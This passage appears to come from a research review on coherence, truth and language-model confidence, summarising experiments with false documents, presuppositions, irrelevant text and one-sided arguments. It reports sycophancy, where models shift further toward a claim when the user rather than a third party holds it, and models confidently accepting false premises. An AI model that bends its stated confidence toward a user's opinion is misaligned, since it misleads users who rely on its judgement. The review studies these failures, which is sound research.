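A coherence measure that sometimes fails to track truth may still track it most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in 2007 and 2008 and found that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, defends the weaker claim that a set's being coherent raises the probability that its statements are true. The increase can be small, and it doesn't imply that a more coherent set is more probable than a less coherent one.

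Hartmann and Trpin tested how well different coherence measures separate true sets of statements from false ones. They generated random probabilities over possible worlds, picked one world as the actual one, and counted a set as true if all its statements held there. They also paired each statement with a piece of true evidence that made it more probable, because a fairy tale can be highly coherent without any connection to reality. Their new measure, which divides a set's overlap by the overlap it would have if its statements were independent, did better than the alternatives they tested. They conclude that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. But the simulation assumes that each statement is linked to true evidence, which may not be the case for a user's premises.

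Rejecting information that lowers coherence can help or hurt, depending on what is wrong with the evidence. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents who treated a drop in coherence as a sign that something had gone wrong. This could make their beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but it tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. Premises from a user who has read only one side of a dispute are biased in this way.

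A related simulation shows how such an agent can get stuck. In *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, Justin and Trpin (2025) had groups of ten agents learn how clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass were related. Each agent received 100 observations per round for 300 rounds. At first, all observations came from a misleading source, and the agents started by believing what it implied. The chance of a misleading observation then fell by one percentage point per round, so from round 100 onwards all observations were accurate.

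Some agents learned from all the information they received, and their beliefs became accurate. Others accepted new information only if it left the state of the world they thought most likely at least as coherent as before. On average, these agents' beliefs stayed inaccurate and changed little after round 100, even though all the new evidence was correct. This happened with all three coherence measures that Justin and Trpin tried, though the average final error was smallest with Shogenji's ratio.

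Justin and Trpin designed the misleading source to be more coherent than the truth. They consider this realistic, because conspiracy theories often offer simpler and more coherent explanations than the evidence does. They had not yet tested a misleading source that was less coherent than the truth, and they expect that even agents who filter by coherence might then favor accurate information.

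## Confidence when supplied documents or presuppositions are false

The proofs about coherence can't show how a language model treats a false premise, so researchers give a model a document they know to be false, or a question that presupposes something false, and measure the effect on its confidence. The ideal design is the crossed test, which varies the truth of the premises separately from the support they give the claim. None of the experiments in this section does so completely, which limits what each can show.

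### Six kinds of evidence

Kim and colleagues tested the widest range of evidence. They took science questions from a set called SciQ, trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each question came with original evidence, a passage or worked solution that leads to the right answer. From this they made five other kinds:

- *Conflicting* evidence replaces every sentence with one that conflicts with it.
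- *Contradictory* evidence keeps the original and adds conflicting versions of half its sentences.
- *Incomplete* evidence leaves out about half the sentences.
- *Irrelevant* evidence belongs to a different question.
- *Coincidental* evidence reaches the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or, in mathematics, a wrong calculation.

The table shows how conflicting evidence changed each model's average confidence. The first figure in each cell is the result without evidence, and accuracy comes from the runs with stated percentages.

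| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Stated percentage | Token probability | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | SciQ | 0.670 → 0.572 | 0.851 → 0.827 | 0.671 → 0.638 | 0.874 → 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.846 → 0.702 | 0.827 → 0.797 | 0.834 → 0.759 | 0.921 → 0.862 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 0.078 → 0.023 | 0.740 → 0.931 | 0.218 → 0.738 | 0.422 → 0.838 |
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.730 → 0.675 | 0.925 → 0.875 | 0.621 → 0.653 | 0.872 → 0.871 |
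| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 0.940 → 0.860 | 0.915 → 0.866 | 0.837 → 0.824 | 0.845 → 0.918 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0.240 → 0.165 | 0.924 → 0.883 | 0.354 → 0.372 | 0.506 → 0.529 |

GPT-3.5's result on GSM8K is the best evidence here that confidence follows the premises. Supplying a wrong worked solution raised the model's confidence on all three measures, more than tripling its token-probability confidence, while its accuracy fell almost to zero. But GPT-3.5 could solve very few of these problems unaided, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong solution.

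Stated confidence fell by between 0.02 and 0.05 everywhere else in the table. The one large rise almost exactly offsets these five small falls, so Kim and colleagues found no overall effect of conflicting evidence on stated confidence (p = 0.99). For GPT-4o alone, the fall was significant (p = 0.003).

A fall doesn't show that the model noticed the evidence was false, because irrelevant evidence also lowered confidence. This table gives stated confidence averaged over the three question sets, and adds Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash:

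| Model | No evidence | Irrelevant | Conflicting | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the passage was false or irrelevant. For the other two models, confidence was 0.13 to 0.14 higher with a false passage than with an irrelevant one. So Gemini seems to resist false evidence if the baseline is a prompt with no passage, but to be swayed by it if the baseline is a prompt with an irrelevant passage. The second comparison is fairer in one way, since both prompts contain a passage, but an irrelevant passage should not have changed confidence at all.

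Stated confidence and token-probability confidence also give inconsistent results. With conflicting evidence, Gemini's stated confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.66, but its token-probability confidence rose from 0.87 to 0.91. GPT-4o's two measures moved in opposite directions on SciQ and GSM8K. A passage that names an answer may make the model very likely to write that answer, even if the model gives a lower figure when asked how sure it is. Experimenters who used only one measure could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which one they chose.

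The token-probability calibration errors for GSM8K in this study are best ignored, because at least one of them is impossible. The paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.777 for GPT-3.5 in the no-evidence condition, but ECE cannot exceed the sum of average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.218 + 0.098 = 0.316.

#### Did support and truth vary separately?

Average confidence was lower with conflicting evidence than with the original evidence in all 18 combinations of model, question set and readout for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This would count against the thesis if both versions of the evidence supported an answer equally strongly. But a passage may not support any answer once every sentence in it has been contradicted. In that case, a model that reported P(H | E) would also become less confident. The averages may also describe confidence in different claims, as noted earlier.

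The coincidental evidence for GSM8K comes closer to separating coherence from truth, because it combines false reasoning with a true conclusion. GPT-3.5 stated almost the same confidence with this evidence (0.988) as with a correct solution (0.998). GPT-4o's confidence was 0.830 with this evidence, lower than with a correct solution (0.991) or no solution (0.924), so it reflected something about the quality of the reasoning. But GPT-4o adopted the supplied answer much less often than GPT-3.5 did, and got only 54% of these problems right, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5.

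For science and trivia questions, the coincidental evidence was a passage that gave the right answer as a guess or a vague memory. With this evidence, GPT-3.5's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 0.846 to 0.971, but its stated confidence stayed at about 0.82. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. On the opposing view, it looks more like a success, since a guess is weak evidence and should raise confidence very little. The model may also have copied the passage's hesitant tone into its stated confidence. Its token-probability confidence rose more, from 0.834 to 0.894.

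Another experiment varied the reliability of the source and kept the correct answer in every passage. Stronger passages cited an authoritative source rather than an anonymous post, gave details rather than general statements, reported recent rather than older findings, or described a controlled experiment rather than relying on a witness. Stated confidence was higher for the stronger passages (p = 0.015), and so was agreement among samples (p = 0.038), but token-probability confidence showed no significant difference (p = 0.758). A model that always reported P(H | E) would ignore the source, so the first two results count against the view that models do this. They don't show whether the models gave reliability the right weight, because the passages included no track record for their sources.

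The results are mixed even among these 2024 models. The weaker model followed false evidence closely on the hardest questions. The stronger model lost a little confidence, but no more than it did after reading something irrelevant.

### False passages next to a correct one

A model that searches the web often receives true and false documents together. In Kim and colleagues' test, the effect of contradictory evidence depended on the questions. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed when conflicting sentences were added to the original passage, with confidence going from 0.943 to 0.945. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 95% to 78%, but its stated confidence fell only from 0.998 to 0.949.

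The outcome is worse when the false passages argue for particular wrong answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds passages to the prompt before the model answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write three kinds of passages, which either supported a wrong answer (which they call counterfactual), were on topic but unhelpful, or were unrelated to the question. The tested model received one correct passage, either alone or with two of these passages of the same kind.

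Adding two counterfactual passages to the correct one left average confidence about the same but made many more answers wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.09 over four question sets with only the correct passage. It rose to between 0.45 and 0.53 with the counterfactual passages added, depending on where the correct passage appeared in the prompt.

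The supplied passages contradict each other, so this result doesn't show that confidence follows the premises as a whole. One question asks which planet a cartoon alien comes from. The correct passage names Rigel VII, and the false ones name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The three passages can't all be true, so their overlap and Shogenji's ratio are both zero. A model whose confidence tracked the coherence of everything in the prompt should have become much less confident. So should a model that updates properly, because with three equally credible passages and no other knowledge, each planet has a probability of 1/3. The untrained model chose Omicron Persei 8 and stated 80% confidence, as we would expect if it had relied on one passage and reported how well that passage supported the answer.

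The number of passages may matter too. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so the two counterfactual passages supported the same wrong answer and outnumbered the correct passage. Llama's AUROC on these questions was between 0.29 and 0.40, well below chance, so its confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Llama's ECE averaged 0.78 when all the passages were counterfactual, which means it was highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Its ECE was only 0.27 when all the passages were irrelevant, so its confidence was much further from its accuracy when the passages supported a wrong answer than when they supported none. The passages in this comparison differ in whether they support an answer, but none of them help Llama answer correctly. This complements the comparison between correct and counterfactual passages. Together, the two comparisons cover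 much of the crossed test, but they don't use the same claim in every condition.

Models were also poorly calibrated when given ordinary search results. All four small open models that Liu and colleagues tested had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4 with Wikipedia passages, but they did worse without any. Llama's ECE was 0.54 without passages and between 0.41 and 0.47 with them, depending on the search method and prompt. Documents from a mostly accurate source improve calibration on average, even if false ones damage it badly.

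#### Questions the model could already answer

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) first asked each model 100 questions about common misconceptions without documents. She then repeated only the questions that the model had answered correctly, adding three passages to each prompt, so that the model had some reason to doubt the false passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones to contradict the right answer.

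| False passages out of three | GPT-4o now wrong | Llama-3.1-8B now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

When all three passages were false, GPT-4o lost more than half of its originally correct answers. But it lost 38% even with Wikipedia passages, perhaps because some of them didn't contain the answer. The false passages therefore account for about 19 percentage points of GPT-4o's loss and about 15 of Llama's.

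Yigit-Sert also reports that false passages made wrong answers more confident. The author measured confidence by rating the wording of each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2), rather than using stated percentages or token probabilities. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.61 points higher on average with three false passages than with three Wikipedia passages. Because the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with the Wikipedia passages can't have averaged more than 0.39, so most of them must have been hedged. The study is therefore comparing mistakes where the model probably didn't find a clear answer and hedged with mistakes where it found a clear answer that was false. The more assertive wording in the second case fits the thesis, but it is weak evidence of how likely the model would have rated either answer to be correct.

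### When to fall back on stored knowledge

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for a model that receives unreliable passages:

- *Conflict independence*: if there are counterfactual passages, the model should give about the same answer and confidence as it would with no passages.
- *Noise invariance*: adding irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- *Parametric fallback*: if no passage helps, the model should answer from its stored knowledge.

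To teach these rules, Liu and colleagues had each model write 16 responses to each of about 6,000 questions with mixed passages. Each response had to classify every passage, apply the rules, and then give an answer and a confidence percentage. They discarded responses that misjudged a passage or didn't mention the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score, which left 1,945 examples per model for further training.

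The table compares average ECE and AUROC on mixtures of passages from the four question sets.

| Model | Stated percentage (ECE / AUROC) | P(True) (ECE / AUROC) | Stated, rules in prompt (ECE / AUROC) | Stated, after training (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.479 / 0.434 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.434 / 0.564 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
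| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.464 / 0.592 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.391 / 0.574 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

Training reduced ECE by 0.11 on average, but an ECE around 0.3 is still poor. Putting the rules in the prompt achieved much of this reduction for some models but worsened AUROC for three of the four. For every model, P(True) separated right from wrong answers less well than the stated percentage did. The gains from training carried over to prompts with five passages instead of three and to passages from a real search system. Accuracy rose by one to two percentage points for three models and fell by about five for Llama.

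On the question about the cartoon alien, the trained Llama detected that the three passages disagreed and lowered its confidence to 10%, which is much better than 80% for a wrong answer. But the training teaches the model to detect disagreement rather than falsehood. Every group of training passages that contained a counterfactual passage also contained the correct one. If the only document in the prompt is false, as with the invented trial of the herbal extract, the model may have no disagreement to detect unless it compares the document with its own knowledge.

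#### Documents that know more than the model

The rule about conflicts is also wrong when the documents are better informed than the model. Suppose a model with outdated knowledge gives a probability of 0.8 that a former minister still holds an office and 0.2 that her successor does. Two passages name the successor and one names the former minister. The passages are independent, and each is four times as likely to name a given person if that person holds the office as if the other does.

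The passage naming the former minister cancels one of the two naming the successor, which leaves one passage in favour of the successor. The odds on the successor rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, so each person has a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, the model should ignore all three passages and stay at 0.8 for the former minister. If the passages were 20 times as likely to name the right person as the wrong one, the successor's probability would be 0.83, and a model following the rule would confidently give the wrong name.

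The rule gives exactly the right result if the conflicting passages balance, as they would here with one on each side. Otherwise it discards evidence, and it discards the most when the sources are reliable and the model's knowledge is poor, which are the cases people add a search system to handle.

Liu and colleagues accept that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that stored knowledge may be stale. They defend the rule as a cautious choice for models that can't determine which source is correct, and point out that accuracy didn't fall for most models. But their question sets mostly ask about facts that were settled before the models' training, so the models rarely needed a document to correct outdated knowledge. Questions about recent events would be a harder test of the rule.

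A better rule would weigh the passages by their reliability and independence, then combine the result with the model's prior confidence. The small models in this study may not be able to do that. For them, relying on stored knowledge could still work better than choosing a passage and stating 80% confidence.

### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant text gives a claim no support, so it should leave confidence unchanged whether confidence tracks truth or coherence with the user's premises. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered stated confidence, but Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant passages raised it when the correct passage was also present.

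*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports a rise in confidence in an experiment that controls the claim more tightly. The open model Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning on 500 mathematics problems. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from each piece of reasoning and had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the rating with the same reasoning, but placed a passage from Shakespeare's plays, marked as old data, before the problem.

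| Text before the problem | Top label, nearly complete reasoning | Top label, first half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 50.3% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 57.8% |

The problem and the reasoning are identical in every row, so neither truth nor support can explain the change. Asking for a number from 0 to 99 gave the same pattern with a smaller change. The share of ratings at the maximum rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, and it had less room to rise because most ratings were already at the maximum.

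The extra text also made the model check its work less. When it continued the shortened reasoning, it finished within 64 tokens 21% of the time without Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. In other tests with long irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%. Rodionov and colleagues measured confidence only in Qwen3-32B and didn't measure its calibration, so it is unclear whether the stronger models also become more confident, or how much of Qwen3-32B's extra confidence was mistaken.

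Irrelevant text can also stop a model from answering. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma3-27B, another open Google model, trivia questions it could answer unaided, each with a document on an unrelated topic. The version trained to follow instructions declined to answer 97.6% of the questions. The version without that training declined 3.8% and got 89.4% right. The instruction-trained version seems to have learned to base its answers on the document. That would help explain why a model follows a false document even when it can answer correctly without it.

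Whether irrelevant text raises or lowers confidence may depend on what else is in the prompt. Confidence rose in the two experiments where the model already had a correct passage or its own reasoning to rely on. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Yeh and Li, the irrelevant passage was the only one, and the models became less confident or declined to answer. This explanation is a guess, because no single study has varied what else the prompt contains. Either way, a study of false premises needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length and position. Without one, researchers may mistake the effect of extra text for an effect of the premise.

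### Questions that presuppose something false

A user can supply a false premise without asserting it. The question "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" presupposes that she won three, but she won two. Let E be the presupposition and H a particular answer, such as "She won her third Nobel Prize in 1921". H can be true only if E is, so P(H) can't be greater than P(E). A model that assigns a very low probability to a third prize should assign no higher probability to any particular year, and should preferably point out the mistake.

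Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, put 110 questions with false presuppositions to the small model that Apple lets developers use in apps on its devices. They counted a reply as a confident error if the model answered the question, rather than declining or challenging the presupposition, and stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

| Model | Confident errors |
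|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% |

All four models have about three or four billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Apple's model declined only 0.7% of 150 control questions, which had no false presuppositions. It declined or challenged 30.9% of the questions with false presuppositions, so it did detect some of the mistakes.

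The model's stated confidence, however, was near the maximum for almost every answer. On ordinary factual questions it averaged 98.8, with an AUROC of 0.47. The 69.1% figure therefore measures how often the model accepted the false presupposition and answered, and doesn't show that the presupposition raised its confidence. Apple's software doesn't provide token probabilities, so Pandey and colleagues couldn't check whether those were more informative.

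The control questions vary whether the presupposition is true, which is half of the crossed test. But the true and false presuppositions appear in different questions, and nobody asked the model separately whether each presupposition was true. Asking would distinguish a model that doesn't know how many Nobel Prizes Curie won from one that knows but answers anyway. It would also allow a consistency check without an answer key, because the probability a model gives an answer should never exceed the probability it gives the answer's presupposition.

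Agreement among samples worked much better than stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and had the system decline if the answers disagreed too much. On a test set of 76 questions with false presuppositions, confident errors fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the system also answered only 28.2% of ordinary factual questions. Of those answers, 82.8% were right, compared with 42.7% when it answered every question.

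Comparing repeated samples can expose invented details because a model often invents a different one each time. A false document can remove that variation by supplying the same wrong answer for every sample. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, agreement among its samples doubled, from 0.42 to 0.84. A system that declined to answer only when samples disagreed would have returned most of those wrong answers.

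## Confidence under one-sided arguments and user opinions

A user can mislead a model without saying anything false, by giving the arguments for only one side of a dispute. Psychologists studied the effect of such arguments on people long before anyone tested it on large language models. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked 137 students to predict how 20 jurors had voted in each of six legal cases. The jurors were other students who had read the background and both sides' arguments. Some predictors read the same material, some read only the background, and the rest read the background and one side's arguments. Each gave a best guess and a range they were 90% sure contained the real number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

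| Arguments read | Best guess, votes for plaintiff | Width of range | Average error (share of jurors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.21 |
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.18 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 | 0.18 |

The students who read one side knew that the jurors had read both, and the arguments added no facts to the background, but these students still leaned towards the side they had read. They should also have given wider ranges than the students who read everything, because they knew less, but their ranges were slightly narrower. Brenner and colleagues connect this to an older psychological idea that confidence rises with the coherence of the available information. One side's case is more coherent than two conflicting cases. The bias was largest when the jurors were evenly split, and it shrank greatly when people had to judge how strong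 the missing side was.

How far a one-sided argument should move someone who knows it is one-sided depends on how much more likely the argument would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5, and its advocate will use a strong argument if there is one. A strong argument exists with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Hearing a strong argument should then raise the claim's probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, while hearing a weak one should lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. In four experiments, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other.

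### Disputed questions

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion. Each question came with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same answer. Each model answered every question 50 times with the arguments and 50 times without them, and the majority answer counted as the model's position. The table shows how often that position agreed with the arguments when the prompt listed them in a paragraph.

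| Model | Answering yes or no | Answering "I agree" or "I disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% → 60% | 3% → 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% → 43% | 3% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% → 40% | 3% → 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 10% | 3% → 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% → 43% | 0% → 10% |

Agreement rose in every case, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the answer format. The same arguments led Mistral to agree on three questions in one format and 16 in the other, so the support they gave can't fully explain the rise. Asking the model to confirm a stated view ("This is something bad. Right?") did not generally make agreement more likely than asking an open question. With yes-or-no answers, the models almost never took a side when asked to confirm a view.

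These results show only the models' positions, which are a crude guide to confidence. A model that went from 24 favourable answers out of 50 to 26 would count as converted, but one that went from 1 to 24 would not. The share of favourable answers would have been a better measure.

To check whether the models were responding to the arguments' content, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, this eliminated the effect of the listed arguments. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that sycophancy can't explain the original results. But a user who lists five arguments for one answer also hints that they prefer it, so the replacement removed both the evidence and the hint. A better control would keep the arguments and have the user say they disagree with them.

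It is also unclear how much the models should have changed their confidence. The questions are public controversies, so their training data probably included most of the arguments and the replies to them. If so, the prompt gave them little new information.

### One added sentence, learned or reported

*Hearsay or Fact?* measures probabilities directly and varies one premise at a time. Each item has a short description of a scene, a claim about it, and an added premise that makes the claim more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a nearby water festival makes that less likely. Human writers wrote the added premises for an existing dataset, which labels each one as strengthening or weakening the claim.

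The model gave its probability for the claim in separate calls, once without the added premise and once with each version of it. Some prompts introduced the premise with "Here is something else you learned", and others with "Someone said that". The main measure is how far the probability moved in the labelled direction, averaged over a premise that strengthens the claim (S) and one that weakens it (W). If p₀ is the probability without either premise,

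movement = ½ × [(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½ × (p_S − p_W)

The starting probability cancels out, so the measure depends only on the gap between the two later answers. A movement of 25 points means those answers were 50 points apart.

The experiment covered 15 configurations, each a model run with particular settings.

| Configuration | Movement, "you learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) | Share of movement kept |
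|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 79% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.8 | 7.6 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 63% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19.2 | 5.6 | 71% |
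| Qwen3-8B, cloud | 18.7 | 3.8 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 18.6 | 2.0 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Xing4.0-29B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 84% |

On average, every configuration's probability moved in the labelled direction. In 13 of the 15 configurations, it moved significantly less when the evidence was presented as hearsay than when it was presented as something "learned". The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. This is evidence against the strict form of the thesis, because a model that always reported P(H | E) would give the same answer with both wordings.

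#### Was the movement too large?

The data are not enough to determine this, because the labels give only the direction in which a premise should shift confidence. Nobody collected human probabilities for the same items, and a premise labelled as strengthening might justify raising confidence by two points or by forty.

The drop for hearsay has no correct size either, since the prompt doesn't say who "someone" is. Let e be the probability of the premise before anyone mentions it, and L the speaker's reliability ratio. Learning the premise raises its probability from e to 1, while hearing it from the speaker raises it only part of the way, and the claim's probability moves in proportion. If the report bears on the claim only through the premise, the share of the movement that should remain is

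share kept = e(L − 1) / (1 + e(L − 1))

GPT-6.1 Sol kept 79%. For a premise with e = 0.2, that is correct if the anonymous speaker is about 20 times as likely to state the premise when it is true as when it is false. For a premise with e = 0.5, a ratio of about 8 is enough. With e = 0.2 and a ratio of 4, only 38% should remain. The models may therefore be giving far too much weight to an anonymous speaker's word, or they may already rate most of the added premises as plausible.

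#### Movement in the wrong direction

Besides shrinking the movement, hearsay made answers move against the label more often in all seven configurations where the paper compares the two wordings. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. In one item about two college football players, the added premise was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the claim from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when someone had said it.

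An implausible report should leave the probability near 80%, or slightly below. Dismissing that report makes sense because it conflicts with the scene, but it is hard to see why the report should make the claim certain. *Hearsay or Fact?* suggests that "someone said" may imply that the user doubts the statement. Some reversals are also noise, since repeating a prompt changed the answer by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for the local Qwen3-8B.

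The way the experimenter asks for a probability can matter more than the wording of the premise. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) from 25% to 14%, while its movement fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 points. For OLMo-2-7B, the share of extreme answers fell from 42% to 5%, but movement fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points, a much bigger loss than hearsay caused. A format that leaves the probability room to move can therefore also make a small model less responsive to evidence.

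### The same opinion from the user and from someone else

Atwell and colleagues tried to separate sycophancy from proper updating by attributing the user's opinion to someone else. Their three tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was socially acceptable.

Each question had three versions. The neutral version asked the model to suppose that some evidence was true and then give the probability of the claim. The third-party version said that a named person believed the claim because of that evidence. The user version replaced the name with "I".

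The study measures movement in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the logarithms are natural, a shift of 0.069 would move a probability from 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1.163 from 50% to about 76%.

| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Error in neutral version | Change in error, neutral to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.307 | +0.059 |
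| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.293 | +0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.454 | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.257 | +0.016 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.197 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.269 | +0.004 |

Comparing the user's opinion with the same opinion from a third party gives the best evidence of sycophancy here, because only the speaker changes. All six models moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user. The difference was large for the small Llama models and very small for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This extra movement would be justified only if the models had some reason to think the user was better informed than the third party, and the prompts gave none.

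The shift in confidence from the neutral prompt to the third-party prompt is harder to interpret. The neutral prompt tells the model to suppose that the evidence is true, while the other two present it as somebody's reason for a belief. Doubt about the evidence should lower the model's confidence, and the opinion may raise it. A small total shift could therefore be the sum of two larger shifts in opposite directions.

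#### Consistency and accuracy

The errors in the table come from the consistency check by Atwell and colleagues described earlier. It compares the model's stated posterior, P(H | E), with the one that Bayes' rule gives from its prior, P(H), and its other answers:

P*(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)(1 − P(H))]

The error is the root mean square of the difference between this figure and the probability the model stated. Without anyone's opinion, the models' errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.45. Adding the user's opinion changed them by at most 0.06, so most of the inconsistency was not due to sycophancy.

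The opinion's effect looks much larger when the study separates cases where GPT-4o mini's neutral answer was above the calculated posterior from those where it was below, but this split largely determines whether the error rises or falls. When the neutral answer was too high and the user's opinion raised it further, the error grew by 0.097, but raising a number that is already too high must increase its error. When the neutral answer was too low and the opinion raised it, the error fell by 0.104, which is also to be expected unless the new answer overshoots.

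The calculated posterior also gives the user's opinion no weight. Suppose the posterior is 0.70, and the user is 1.5 times as likely to express that opinion if the claim is true as if it is false. The right answer is then 0.78, but a model that answers 0.78 is scored as having an error of 0.08.

A model can be consistent with its own prior and still be wrong. If it gives a false rumour a prior of 0.9 and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the rumour is false as if it is true, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.82. A model that answers 0.82 has no error on this measure, although it is still confident in a falsehood. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also have no error, and it would never move towards a user's opinion.

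#### What calibration and training changed

Atwell and colleagues propose two kinds of remedy. One adjusts the model's priors to match how often the claims are true, then multiplies each posterior's odds by the same factor as its prior's odds. If a prior of 0.8 becomes 0.6, its odds fall from 4 to 1.5, so a posterior of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes 0.77 (odds of 3.4). This requires knowing whether the original claims are true. The priors' average Brier score improved from 0.296 to 0.158. Adjusting both priors and posteriors also narrowed the gap between stated and calculated posteriors, but adjusting only the priors widened it.

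That gain doesn't mean the models updated better. The method multiplies the odds of the stated and calculated posteriors by the same factor, so the distance between them in log odds stays the same, except where a probability is exactly 0 or 1. Calibration also barely changed the extra shift towards the user's opinion, which stayed at 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell from 0.624 to 0.613 for Llama 3.2 3B.

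The other remedy is further training, which the study tried on Llama 3.2 1B. In BayesSFT, the model learned to repeat its most consistent posteriors in all three versions of a question. In BayesDPO, it learned to prefer the more consistent of two candidate posteriors. Both significantly reduced the gap from the calculated posterior, but their effects on the shifts differed:

| Training | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Neutral to user |
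|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

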